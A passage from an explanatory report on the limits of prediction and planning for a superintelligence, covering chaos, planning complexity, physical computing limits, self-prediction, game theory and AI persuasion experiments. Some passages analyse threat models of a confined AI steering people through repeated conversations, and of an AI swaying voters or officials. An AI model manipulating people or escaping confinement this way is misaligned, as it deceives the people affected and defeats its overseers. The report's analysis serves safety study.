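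Heninger and Johnson describe two kinds of chaos in which even statistics can be unpredictable. In non-stationary chaos, the statistics change unpredictably, so a long record of the past may be a poor guide to the future. In multistable chaos, the system can settle into different patterns of behaviour depending on how it starts. For example, some climate models allow the same planet to be either mostly ice-free or frozen over, with entirely different weather in each case. If a forecaster can't tell which pattern the system will enter, averages from one of them may be useless. Some regularities can persist, such as the way a fluid's energy is divided among eddies of different sizes. A superintelligence might find others that people have missed, but it couldn't recover the detail lost to chaos.

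Much of what people build isn't chaotic in normal use, because engineers design it to behave predictably. Water in a kettle boils at about 100 °C whether it starts at 10 °C or 20 °C, so an error in the starting temperature disappears. In a digital computer, each circuit treats a slightly wrong voltage as a clean 0 or 1 and passes on a corrected signal, so small errors don't build up over billions of steps. In such systems λ is negative, and the formula puts no limit on the forecast. A planner with several routes to its goal can prefer one that depends on systems like these over one that depends on the weather.

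### Steering in place of forecasting

An agent that can keep acting doesn't need to predict all the way to its goal. A good pinball player, for example, waits until the ball comes near a flipper and then sends it where she wants, without working out the next twelve collisions.

The rule "square and subtract 1.9" shows how little effort this can take. At the average growth rate, an error of 0.001 grows to only about 0.016 after five steps. The rule leaves the number −0.966 unchanged, but a number that starts 0.001 away will drift off completely within about a dozen steps if left alone, because errors near this point grow by a factor of 1.93 per step. A controller that can measure the number to within 0.001 and nudge it after every step can hold it there indefinitely, using nudges no larger than 0.003 and never predicting more than one step ahead.

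If the controller can act only once every five steps, it needs nudges of up to about 0.03. If it can act only every ten steps, the error grows to roughly 0.7 between corrections, and the nudges must be about 250 times as large as when it acts every step. A controller limited to small nudges must therefore act more often. Because the error nearly doubles at each step, the controller must also receive about one new bit of information per step just to keep its uncertainty from growing.

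Chaos can even reduce the energy needed to steer a system, since a small push can have a large effect later. In the early 1980s, NASA engineers redirected an old satellite, ISEE-3, to a comet. The satellite had little fuel left, so they chose small course changes that the gravity of the Earth and Moon amplified. This worked because they could predict its path well enough to choose the right push, and could track it and correct its course along the way.

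A plan that relies on one early push and no later corrections is much less plausible. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes stories in which a confined AI says something that slightly changes a listener's tone of voice, setting off a chain of events too complicated for any human to follow that ends in the outcome the AI wanted. If the chain passes through anything strongly chaotic, the AI can't predict where it will end, which rules out this method. But an AI that could keep talking to people and see how they responded could correct its plan after each conversation, so chaos wouldn't necessarily stop it from reaching the same outcome.

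To steer, an agent needs measurements, a means of acting, and enough speed to act before errors grow too large to correct. Intelligence alone doesn't supply these. A driver in thick fog has a working steering wheel and quick reflexes but can't see the road. Forecasters can follow a hurricane hour by hour but have no way to turn it. An operator on Earth can't steer a rover around a rock on Mars in real time because the signals take too long to arrive, so the rover needs its own cameras and computer to avoid the rock.

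## What can be computed from a correct model

Suppose an agent knows every rule of its world and the exact present state. It can predict the result of any plan it considers, but it still has to find a good one. With 10 possible actions at each of 30 steps, there are 10^30 plans. If one of the fastest supercomputers could check a plan with each operation, or about a billion billion plans per second, it would take about 32,000 years to check them all.

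A planner can avoid much of this work. If it searches forward from the present and backward from the goal, each search has to cover only 15 steps. Together they examine about 2 × 10^15 partial plans, which would take the same computer two milliseconds, if it had room to store them. But for a plan of 60 steps, the total is back up to 2 × 10^30.

Many plans also lead to the same state, and a planner that records the states it has reached doesn't have to explore any of them twice. This is how a satnav finds a fast route across a country without trying every sequence of turns. The amount of computation then depends on the number of states, but a world described by 100 yes-or-no facts can have more than 10^30 states.

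### How hard planning is with perfect knowledge

Computer scientists often study planning in STRIPS, a formalism from 1971. A state is a list of conditions, each true or false. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which always follow. A problem with three blocks on a table has 12 conditions, such as "A is on B", and 18 actions. For example, the agent can move block C from A to the table only if C is on A and has nothing on top of it.

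Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that even deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, however long it takes. "Complete" means that a fast method for planning would give a fast method for every other problem in the class. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, but no one has proved it.

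The proof turns any program with limited memory into a planning problem. The conditions record the contents of the program's memory, each step of the program becomes a few actions, and a plan that reaches the goal exists exactly when the program answers yes. A planner that could quickly solve every planning problem could therefore predict the answer of any such program, even one that would run for billions of years.

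A plan can also be too long to carry out. With n true-or-false conditions there are 2^n possible states. The shortest plan never visits a state twice, because the steps between the two visits could be cut, so it has fewer than 2^n steps. Some problems come close to that limit. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, moving 64 discs from one peg to another takes 2^64 − 1 moves. The rule for choosing each move is simple, but at one move per second the job would take about 585 billion years.

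Bylander found that planning is just as hard even when actions are simple, with at most two preconditions and two effects each. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) report in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1* that the exact difficulty is still unknown for actions with one of each. They used a computer to look for the problems of this kind that need the longest plans. With six conditions, the maximum is 39 actions, which took the computer two weeks to prove. With seven, they found a problem that needs 50 actions but couldn't prove that 50 is the maximum.

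### Worst cases and typical cases

These results describe the hardest problems of each size, and a particular problem may be much easier. In the blocks world, a planner can always put the blocks on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up. If it leaves alone any block that is already in its final place, it moves each of the others at most twice. Any plan must move each of those blocks at least once, so this plan is never more than twice as long as the shortest one. But no known method quickly finds the shortest plan for every arrangement.

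Bylander notes that many hard kinds of problem seem to be hard only within narrow ranges. He also cites his finding that, under certain statistical assumptions, an efficient method can solve most planning problems. But real problems aren't drawn at random, so this doesn't guarantee that the ones people care about are easy.

Cryptographers look for problems that are hard in nearly every case. The rules of AES, a standard cipher, are public, but nobody knows a practical way to recover a well-chosen 256-bit key from an encrypted message. A complete model of the cipher would not give a system a practical way to do this. The system would have a better chance of getting the key by finding a copy that someone had written down.

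### Searching deeper in chess

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* includes an experiment on how much extra search helps in chess, where the program knows all the rules. Stockfish played itself 100 times and stopped after 20 moves, which gave 100 different positions. It then chose a move in each position several times, and the limit on how many further positions it could examine doubled each time. The experimenters also ran a four-hour search of about 17 billion positions (2^34) and used its three best moves as the benchmark.

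Once the program was searching more than about half a million positions, doubling the search changed its chosen move only about 5% of the time. It was no more likely to choose a gold-standard move after examining a billion positions than after 8 million. The paper concludes that exponential increases in search bring only modest gains.

But according to the paper itself, a player who finds a better move 5% of the time (about two moves in a 40-move game), and never a worse one, will win 60–70% of games. The paper gives no calculation for this figure, but if each doubling did bring a 65% score, ten doublings would give odds of nearly 500 to 1 by the formula behind chess ratings.

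The experiment doesn't show that the changed moves were better, though. The number of positions searched doubled seven times between 8 million and a billion, and each doubling changed about one move in 20, but the program came no closer to the gold standard. Many of the changes were probably between moves of about equal value. The test could also miss real improvements, because it didn't count a switch from the third-best move to the best one as an improvement. The sample was also small, since 5% of 100 positions is only five moves.

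The experiment also doesn't support the paper's conclusion that superintelligences would plan only modestly better than people. It compared Stockfish with itself at levels where it already beats every human, so the results may have been flat only because few better moves were left to find. The paper also mentions that AlphaZero decisively beat Stockfish in a 1,000-game match. AlphaZero won 155 games and lost six while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second. It had learned to judge positions better, so it needed much less search.

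### Processes without shortcuts

Predicting an outcome can require a long calculation even when there are no choices to make. A process is computationally irreducible if no one can find its outcome faster than by running it step by step. The physicist Stephen Wolfram conjectured in the 1980s that most processes are irreducible.

*Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) illustrates the idea with rows of black and white cells. A fixed rule, one of 256, sets each cell's next colour from its present colour and those of its two neighbours. Computing the 1,000th row step by step from a single black cell takes about a million cell updates. Under rule 158 the rows follow a simple repeating pattern, so a program can write out the 1,000th row's roughly 2,000 cells directly. No one has found a similar shortcut for rule 30, whose rows look random.

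Irreducibility is hard to define exactly. Zwirn and Delahaye call a process irreducible if every program that can find its nth state, for any n, must produce along the way data from which each earlier state can quickly be recovered. They don't require the program to produce the earlier states themselves, because a program could compute a slightly altered version of each state and correct only the last one, which would hardly count as a shortcut. They prove that no program can find the nth state of an irreducible process more than a constant factor faster than the most efficient step-by-step simulation.

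A constant-factor speedup can still be very useful to a planner. If a computer can simulate a year of an irreducible process in an hour, the planner gets its forecast in time, even though the computer can't skip any steps. The definition also concerns only exact states. About half the cells in a late row of rule 30 are black, and a planner that needs only this proportion doesn't have to compute the row.

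Proving that a particular process is irreducible requires ruling out every possible shortcut, including those no one has thought of. Zwirn and Delahaye leave this as an open problem for rule 30 and several other candidates. One of their candidates, 2^n written in decimal, shows how easy it is to overlook a shortcut. Squaring 2 ten times in a row gives 2^1,024, which takes 1,024 doublings to reach from 1. For large n, repeated squaring with fast multiplication takes far less work than computing every power along the way, so by Zwirn and Delahaye's theorem this candidate isn't irreducible.

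### The cost of exact chemistry

Physicists have had the basic equation for electrons in molecules since 1926, but they can solve it exactly only for very small systems. Electrons repel each other, so a calculation can't treat them one at a time. The exact method first chooses a set of orbitals, which describe where an electron can be, and then considers every way of distributing the electrons among them. Electrons have one of two spins. With m orbitals, *Ab initio Calculations of Optical Properties of Clusters* (2016) gives the number of arrangements as the number of ways to place the electrons of one spin in m orbitals, multiplied by the same number for the other spin. If half the electrons have each spin, the formula gives:

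| Electrons | Orbitals | Arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 63,504 |
| 20 | 20 | 3.4 × 10^10 |
| 30 | 30 | 2.4 × 10^16 |
| 40 | 40 | 1.9 × 10^22 |

A caffeine molecule has 102 electrons, which would have about 10^59 possible arrangements in 102 orbitals. Describing more finely where the electrons can be takes more orbitals, which also increases the number of arrangements. A pair of boron atoms has only ten electrons, but they have about 10^12 possible arrangements in a commonly used set with many more orbitals than electrons.

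*Go Green* (2024) describes an exact calculation for propane, a molecule with 26 electrons. It covered 1.3 × 10^12 arrangements and took 113.6 hours on 256 nodes of a computer cluster. The result was exact only for the very small set of orbitals chosen. *Breaking the Quadrillion Determinant Barrier in Numerically Exact Configuration Interaction* (2025) reports a calculation for a single magnesium atom that covered more than 10^15 arrangements and took less than 8.6 hours on 1,500 nodes. At the growth rate in the table, handling a thousand times as many arrangements allows only about five more electrons.

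Chemists therefore usually approximate. *Cluster decomposition of full configuration interaction wave functions* (2017) describes several ways. One is to start from a single arrangement of the electrons and consider only those that differ from it by moving one or two electrons. This can go wrong even for two identical molecules too far apart to affect each other. The energy of the pair should equal the sum of the energies calculated for each molecule separately. But the separate calculations let up to two electrons move in each molecule, while the joint calculation lets only two move in total, so the energies don't match.

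Another approximation treats only some of the electrons and orbitals exactly, and someone has to judge which ones matter. A third searches for the important arrangements and ignores the rest. According to *Go Green*, only a tiny fraction of arrangements significantly affect the energy. This method can't guarantee that it includes every important arrangement, and it works less well when many matter about equally.

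Chemists usually aim to calculate energies to within about one kilocalorie per mole, which they call chemical accuracy. An error of that size in a reaction's energy barrier changes the reaction's predicted speed at room temperature about fivefold. An error five times as large changes it several thousandfold, which could easily ruin a plan that depends on the reaction.

Approximations can sometimes reach this accuracy on problems far too large for the exact method. *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy* (2026) reports such a calculation for a model of the iron-molybdenum cluster in the enzyme that bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. Researchers had often cited this cluster as a problem that might need a quantum computer. The calculation covers only a model of the cluster, so it doesn't settle how the whole enzyme works.

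### Physical ceilings

Faster computers help, but physics limits how fast they can get. A machine's energy limits how many operations it can perform per second, and its entropy limits how many bits it can store. *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, by the physicist Seth Lloyd, calculates that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second if it used all the energy in its mass. His later paper, *Computational capacity of the universe*, estimates that all the matter in the universe could have performed at most 10^120 operations on 10^90 bits since the Big Bang.

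Even this much computation adds little to the length of plan that a planner can find by trying every option. Suppose the planner has ten options at each step and needs only one operation to check each plan. Lloyd estimated in about 2001 that all human-made computers had performed at most 10^31 operations in the previous two years, which is enough to check every 31-step plan. The one-kilogram computer could check every 58-step plan in a year, and the whole universe could have checked every 120-step plan in its history.

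The ceilings also rule out large tables. A table with one row for each of the 10^100 joint states of the workshop described earlier would need at least ten billion times as many bits as the matter in the universe can store. Lloyd raises the limit to 10^120 bits if gravity can also store information, though he warns that physicists have no complete quantum theory of gravity. Those 10^120 bits would be enough for one bit per row, but not for the 10^200 probabilities of moving between states.

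Lloyd points out that his figures are also the minimum a quantum computer would need to simulate the entire universe accurately. No machine inside the universe can meet that minimum, so the strong version of the claim is physically impossible if a complete model has to follow every particle.

Omohundro (2014), in *The Whole Universe Can’t Search 500 Bits*, argues from similar figures that the universe couldn't try every combination of 500 bits, even as a quantum computer. This is true if it has to try them one at a time, since there are about 3 × 10^150 combinations. But Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method, needs only about the square root of that number of steps, which is well within Lloyd's limit. With it, the universe could search at most about 800 bits, the equivalent of 100 characters of ordinary text.

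### Finding good answers without trying everything

Most of these limits apply to a planner that tries every possibility or needs an exact answer. Many problems have a structure that makes this unnecessary. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of places, is a standard example of a hard problem. In 2006, mathematicians found the shortest route through 85,900 points, from a problem in chip manufacturing, and proved that it was the shortest. The number of possible routes has more than 386,000 digits, but the mathematicians could rule out almost all of them without checking them individually. A delivery company doesn't need a provably shortest route, because one that is 1% longer costs only slightly more.

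*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) applies a similar argument to forecasting, in response to critics who say that looking further ahead takes exponentially more computation. In a forecasting tournament, the best participants predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days away. Some of these top forecasters spent only a few hours a day on it, so they probably didn't consider vastly more factors than the others.

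The paper also describes a professor who predicted fairly well how Poland's economy would respond to the move from socialism to a market economy, using only inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate. He expected unemployment to rise faster than it did because he hadn't allowed for the government's reluctance to close factories. A better model might need only that one extra factor. These examples show that ordinary forecasters are well short of the limit, but not how far short.

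An agent with a correct model can usually check a plan much more easily than it can find one. If the results of actions are certain, checking a 30-step plan takes only 30 predictions. The agent can therefore use an unreliable method to suggest plans and then reject those that fail in the model, so bad suggestions only waste time. AlphaZero similarly uses a trained neural network to suggest promising moves and search to test them.

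Learned shortcuts can also replace the simulation itself. A protein is a chain that folds into a particular shape. If each of 100 links could take three positions, the chain would have about 5 × 10^47 possible shapes. Simulating the physics avoids trying them all, but a typical simulation advances only about a millionth of a billionth of a second at a time. One millisecond of folding therefore takes about a trillion steps, and each step requires calculating the forces among thousands of atoms. AlphaFold skips the simulation and often predicts the final shape within minutes. It learned from about 170,000 structures that experimenters had worked out and from records of how related proteins differ.

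AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape quickly, but it doesn't calculate how the protein folds, so it reveals little about the intermediate steps. It is also less reliable for proteins unlike any in its training data, and some proteins have no single fixed shape to predict.

Learned shortcuts still fail on unfamiliar cases in much simpler settings. In 2026 tests by Nazirjonov and colleagues, for example, they failed on a reshaped block. A simulator that calculates contact forces would have needed only the block's new measurements to handle the change.

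Engineers often use fast, approximate simulations while designing a circuit, then run a slow, detailed one on the most critical parts before manufacturing it. A superintelligence could do the same whenever the detailed calculation was feasible. For a new reaction between large molecules, an exact calculation may be infeasible, and the quickest reliable way to learn the result may be to mix the chemicals.

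## Predicting people, rival agents and oneself

People and machines can learn of a prediction and act differently because of it, whereas chemicals react the same way whether or not anyone has predicted the result. A system that models the whole world also has to model itself, and its own predictions always affect what it does.

### A model that has to include itself

In *Facing Complexity*, Gershenson (2011) objects that Laplace's intelligence would need a complete model of the universe, which would have to contain itself, without end. As Demski and Garrabrant put it, "An agent can't fit inside its own head." Similarly, an exact map of a town painted on its market square would have to show itself, and the map within it would have to show a still smaller map, and so on. The painter has to stop when the next map is smaller than a speck of paint, and a computer has to stop because its memory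 is finite. If it has a trillion bits of memory, a full record of its own state can take up all of them and leave no room for the rest of the world.

An agent needs much less room to store the world's rules than to store every detail of the world. A program can print its own text, and the laws of physics and the universe's starting state might have a description short enough for a small machine to hold. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent with such a description would have the right model but could work out its consequences only very roughly.

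For most purposes, a rough self-model is enough. A planner can know that it will finish a calculation by noon without tracking each of its circuits. It can also make itself predictable. A Foresight Institute blog post suggests that an agent could list its future actions and then follow the list, but adds that this wouldn't be very intelligent, since the agent couldn't respond to anything new.

### A prediction that defeats itself

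More memory wouldn't help a machine that has to predict its own lamp in the following set-up:

1. At ten o'clock, someone asks the machine whether its lamp will be red or green at noon.
2. The machine calculates, and at eleven it announces a colour.
3. A wire carries the announcement to the lamp and switches it to the other colour.
4. At noon, the lamp is green if the machine announced red, and red if it announced green.

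The machine is wrong either way, because its announcement is one of the causes of the event it has to predict. It would be wrong even if it had complete information about the wire and worked out in advance that its announcement would be wrong. Anyone else who knows about the wire can predict the lamp every time after hearing the announcement.

Announcing a probability doesn't help the machine, because an engineer can wire the lamp to turn red whenever the machine gives red a chance of 50% or less, and green otherwise.

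The physicist David Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, gives a version that needs no wire. Someone asks Laplace's intelligence a yes-or-no question in the morning, and it settles on an answer before noon. The states the universe could be in at noon if the intelligence answers "yes" form a set, and the question is whether the universe at noon will be outside that set. If the intelligence answers "yes", the universe will be inside the set, so the answer is wrong. If it answers "no", the universe will be outside the set, so that answer is wrong too.

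This holds whatever the laws of physics are and however fast the intelligence can think. Building a second machine to answer the questions the first cannot answer would not help, because the two together count as one larger machine, which also has a question it cannot answer.

### Wolpert's theorem on physical computers

Wolpert had already proved a similar result for two machines in *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems* (2000). Suppose someone asks computer A, "Will B answer yes?" and asks computer B, "Will A answer no?" A is right if the two answers are the same and B is right if they are different, so exactly one of them is right each time. Their success rates on this pair of questions therefore add up to 100%.

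According to the theorem, no two computers can both predict each other infallibly if people can set up each one independently of the other and ask it any yes-or-no question about the other's answer. If a machine could infallibly predict everything, an independent copy of it could too, and the two would then predict each other infallibly. People could build a second copy of any machine they can build, so none of their machines will be infallible. The proof doesn't depend on chaos or quantum effects, and it holds even for infinitely fast computers and for computers that have no contact after setup.

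But the theorem shows only that a machine can't guarantee a correct answer to *every* question. A machine could still answer most questions correctly. For example, it could be right about every storm and every chemical reaction and wrong only about questions like the one about B. One-way prediction also remains possible, and Wolpert constructs a pair of computers in which one always predicts the other correctly. In a later paper, *Physical limits of inference* (2007), Wolpert says that his results prove Laplace wrong only "in a limited sense".

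These arguments show that the strong version of the claim is false for any machine inside the world it predicts, even one with unlimited memory and speed. The middle version could still be true, because it requires correct predictions only where a stated set of goals depends on them, and few goals depend on a machine announcing the colour of a lamp that is wired to show a different one.

### Knowing how far to trust a forecast

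Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, argues that no system can know in every case where its predictions stop being reliable. Suppose an agent in a chaotic world wants to find the longest time for which its forecasts will stay within a given error, whatever state the world starts in. To confirm an answer, it would have to show that the error stays within that limit along every possible path. Ganguly argues that the halting problem prevents this in general, because no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

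The argument assumes that the agent reasons consistently, by a procedure a computer could follow, and can reason about arithmetic. It also assumes that the agent measures the world with limited precision and that the world could be any deterministic chaotic system. This last assumption matters most, because an agent usually deals with one particular world.

The paper only sketches a proof. It doesn't show in detail how the halting problem turns into a forecasting problem, and it claims no new results about incompleteness or chaos on their own. For a known system, it gives the same formula for the prediction horizon that appeared earlier in this report, so a superintelligence could often calculate roughly how far ahead it could predict. It could also estimate this by comparing many of its old forecasts with what happened, which is how weather forecasters know roughly when their daily forecasts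 stop being useful. This wouldn't require a proof that covered every possible world.

### When the true world is not among the hypotheses

An agent can find out that its forecasts are failing by scoring them, but it may have no better hypothesis to switch to. Solomonoff's ideal learner starts with every computable hypothesis, so if the world is computable, the true hypothesis is among them. An agent inside the world is too small to hold them all, so the true one may be missing. Demski and Garrabrant explain that many guarantees about learning then fail.

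For example, suppose a learner assumes that a coin lands heads either 40% or 60% of the time and gives the two hypotheses equal odds, but the coin is actually fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100. The learner then gives odds of about 4 × 10^17 to one (1.5 to the hundredth power) in favour of one hypothesis, though both are false. If the other side of the coin later pulls equally far ahead, the learner becomes just as confident in the other hypothesis, and it will keep switching between the two forever.

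Its forecasts are better than its beliefs, because it will usually give heads a chance of about 40% or 60%, which isn't far from the truth. Over time it predicts almost as well as the better of its two hypotheses. But a planner often needs more than a forecast of the next observation. Demski and Garrabrant warn that a learner in this position may badly misjudge averages and hidden quantities and fail to identify what causes what. Even for AIXI, the known guarantees about its *actions* assume that the true world is among its hypotheses.

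Other agents make prediction harder, because they may be modelling the predictor in turn. If A predicts B by running a copy of B's program, and B's program runs a copy of A's, neither calculation ever finishes. To avoid this, theorists have proposed a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device. Where a definite answer would contradict itself, as with the lamp, the device answers at random.

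In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues use such oracles to design ideal agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. They prove that the true universe is among these agents' hypotheses and that the agents can predict each other consistently. This is compatible with Wolpert's theorem, because two agents can be right about the probabilities of each other's choices without knowing what the other will choose. But agents based on reflective oracles need unlimited computing power, as Demski and Garrabrant note, so no one could build them.

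An agent can also use itself as evidence about other agents. If it knows that another agent runs a similar program, it can expect the other to choose as it does in a similar situation. Meulemans and colleagues show that this reasoning can let agents cooperate where standard game theory predicts they won't. The reasoning is less useful against an opponent that wants to be unpredictable.

### Rivals

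In the game of matching pennies, Ann and Ben each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails, then show them. Ann wins Ben's penny if the two match, and Ben wins Ann's if they differ. Ann is trying to copy Ben's choice and Ben is trying to reverse Ann's, as in the two questions from Wolpert's proof.

Suppose Ann shows heads with probability p, and Ben knows p. By always showing the side she shows less often, he wins an average of |2p − 1| pennies per round. If she shows heads 60% of the time, he wins an average of 20 pennies in 100 rounds. His average winnings are zero only when p = ½. Ann can therefore break even on average against any opponent by tossing her penny, as long as the opponent can't see or predict the toss. A superintelligence with a complete model of the game would know that its chance of winning a round was one half, but it couldn't raise that chance.

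If both players toss their pennies, neither can do better by changing strategy. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time.

Random play also wins nothing from a weak opponent. If Ben can guess a careless player's choice 60% of the time, he wins 20 pennies in 100 rounds by guessing and none by tossing a coin. People who try to choose at random tend to switch sides too often. In the 1950s, engineers at Bell Labs built machines that looked for such patterns in people's choices, and the machines won more than half their rounds. But a player who exploits a pattern becomes predictable too, so a stronger opponent could play a simple pattern as bait and then break it.

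The Foresight Institute post takes this further and says that in a world with many superintelligences, none could predict any detail on which they compete. Its example is two identical chess computers, each of which, on its turn, sees one move further into the game than its opponent just did. This claim is too strong, because a chess player in check may have only one legal reply, which even an equal opponent can predict. Being unpredictable helps only when an agent has several good options and its rival would gain by knowing which one it will choose.

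### Forecasts that change what they forecast

In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasts have a similar problem. If a respected institute forecasts a slump and businesses believe it, they will change their plans, and the slump may then come at a different time or not at all. A revised forecast that allowed for this reaction would cause another reaction. He illustrated the problem with Sherlock Holmes, who is fleeing by train from Professor Moriarty and must decide whether to get off at Canterbury or stay on to Dover. Moriarty wants to choose the same station and Holmes wants to choose a different one, so they are playing the game called matching pennies.

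A forecaster can often allow for how people will react to a forecast, although Morgenstern concluded that accurate economic forecasting was impossible in principle. Suppose an app publishes a forecast that x cars will use a bridge this evening, and 900 − x/2 cars come because some drivers avoid the bridge when the forecast is high. A forecast of 300 would bring 750 cars and a forecast of 750 would bring 525, but a forecast of 600 would be accurate because it would bring 600.

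Economists proved in 1954 that when a forecast affects the outcome it predicts, at least one correct forecast still exists, as long as small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the outcome. Wolpert likewise points out that control engineering refutes the claim that a prediction can't take account of its own effect.

If the reaction is abrupt, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose 1,000 drivers all stay away when the forecast is above 500 and all come when it is 500 or less. Any number the app publishes will then be wrong. Demski and Garrabrant describe a mapmaker who must draw a road still under construction, while the builders look at each map and build the road to disprove it.

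Sometimes several forecasts would each be correct if published. If depositors believe their bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, but if they believe it is sound, it survives. A trusted forecaster can then decide what happens by choosing which forecast to publish. For a system with goals, publishing a forecast is an action like any other, and the system's world model has to include the forecast's effects.

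An agent can also respond to what happens instead of forecasting it. Gershenson estimates that no one can predict a car's position in city traffic much more than two minutes ahead, because so much depends on other drivers, pedestrians and lights. He designed traffic lights that instead favour whichever street has more cars waiting or approaching, which gathers the cars into groups that can pass through together. He reports that this cut waiting times by more than half.

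### Can anyone predict a person?

A person may be hard to predict even without trying to be. Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the brain is one reason. Individual neurons, small networks of neurons and neurons in sense organs can all behave chaotically, though not under all conditions. Heninger and Johnson think this probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour impossible to predict. If so, a superintelligence might find people harder to manipulate, because it couldn't always foresee how someone would respond to what it said. Heninger and Johnson doubt in particular that it could gain precise, long-term control over a person.

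They acknowledge that no one knows whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic, or how its chaos affects behaviour. Chaotic neurons don't necessarily make a person's choices chaotic. Someone may catch the same train two mornings in a row even though her neurons never fire in exactly the same way twice. The argument is most plausible when a person is so closely divided between options that a tiny difference could change the choice.

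Researchers have also tested how well they can predict people's lives. In the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results appeared in 2020, 160 teams had thousands of facts about each of more than 4,000 American families, collected between a child's birth and age nine. They predicted six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The best models explained only about 20% of the variation in grades and material hardship, and about 5% in the other four outcomes. Even at 20%, the typical error was only about 11% smaller than if one had guessed the average for everyone. A simple model using four facts about each family did almost as well as the best ones.

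This suggests that a superintelligence with the same files would have fallen far short of predicting how each child's life would go. It doesn't show that the outcomes were unpredictable in principle, because the survey left out much about each child's life, and a few thousand families is a small sample for learning complicated patterns. Six years is also a long time, in which a parent may lose a job or a child may meet an unusually good teacher.

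Choices in the next few seconds are easier to predict. Centaur, a language model described in 2025, was trained on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. It predicted the choices of new participants better than psychologists' specialised models did in almost every experiment. But participants in those experiments chose from a short list of options, and the model was given their earlier choices.

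### Persuasion without exact prediction

An agent can change someone's mind without knowing in advance what the person will say. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this kind of influence, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. Most conversations lasted about 15 minutes. The researchers compared the changes in ratings with those in a control group, who chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

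| Human persuaders | Average shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers then let 43 of them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. The debaters' average shift rose to 9.7 points, still 4.1 points below the AI's, and the improvement could have been due to chance. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

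The AI's advantage seems to have come mainly from how much it could say. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limits also cut the factual claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Among the groups of humans and AIs, those that made more claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. The researchers had told the AI to persuade by giving information, so it didn't need a detailed theory of each person's mind. It could also read each reply before writing the next message.

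In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after the conversation. Professional canvassers, from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years, increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group. The AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Much of the effect didn't last. When the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments five to ten months later, the AI's average effect on those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating about four and a half months later. The participants were volunteers in online surveys who had agreed to talk to a stranger. An AI might be less persuasive when people can close the window,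 or more persuasive when they talk to it every day.

An AI can influence a group's average behavior without predicting exactly what any one person will do. Suppose it talks to a million voters, and each has an independent 5% chance of changing their vote. It can expect 50,000 changed votes, and the true number will almost certainly be within 700 of that, even if the AI can't tell which voters will change. The total is harder to predict if voters influence each other or react to the same news, because their departures from the average no longer cancel out.

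A plan that depends on one particular person is much less certain. Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it when they rated it again a few minutes after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% for the different groups of human persuaders. The AI therefore failed to persuade about half of them. If a plan needs one official's approval and the official has a 5% chance of agreeing, the plan has a 95% chance of failing. If any of 50 such officials could approve it and they decide independently, the chance that at least one agrees is 92%. But an official who refuses might warn the others, which would make their decisions no longer independent.

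## How complete today's learned world models are

Researchers need to know a world's rules to measure how complete a learned model of it is, so most of the evidence comes from board games, street maps, simulated planets and video games. In some tests, researchers look for a world model inside a network that learned only to predict the next item in a sequence. In others, they examine programs built to simulate a world, or measure how well a system works out the rules of an unfamiliar game by playing it.

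### The board inside an Othello network

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move flips some of the opponent's discs. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes Othello-GPT, a network that saw only lists of moves and learned to continue them with legal ones. It never saw a board or the rules. The researchers tested whether it kept track of the board anyway:

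1. They gave the network part of a game and recorded the activity inside it.
2. For each of the 64 squares, they trained a probe, a small separate classifier, to work out from that activity whether the square was black, white or empty.
3. They altered the activity so that the probes would read a different board, and checked whether the network's predicted moves changed to match.

The probes could read the board. The third step matters because a probe can find information that the network never uses. In that step, the predicted moves changed, even for boards that no real game could produce.

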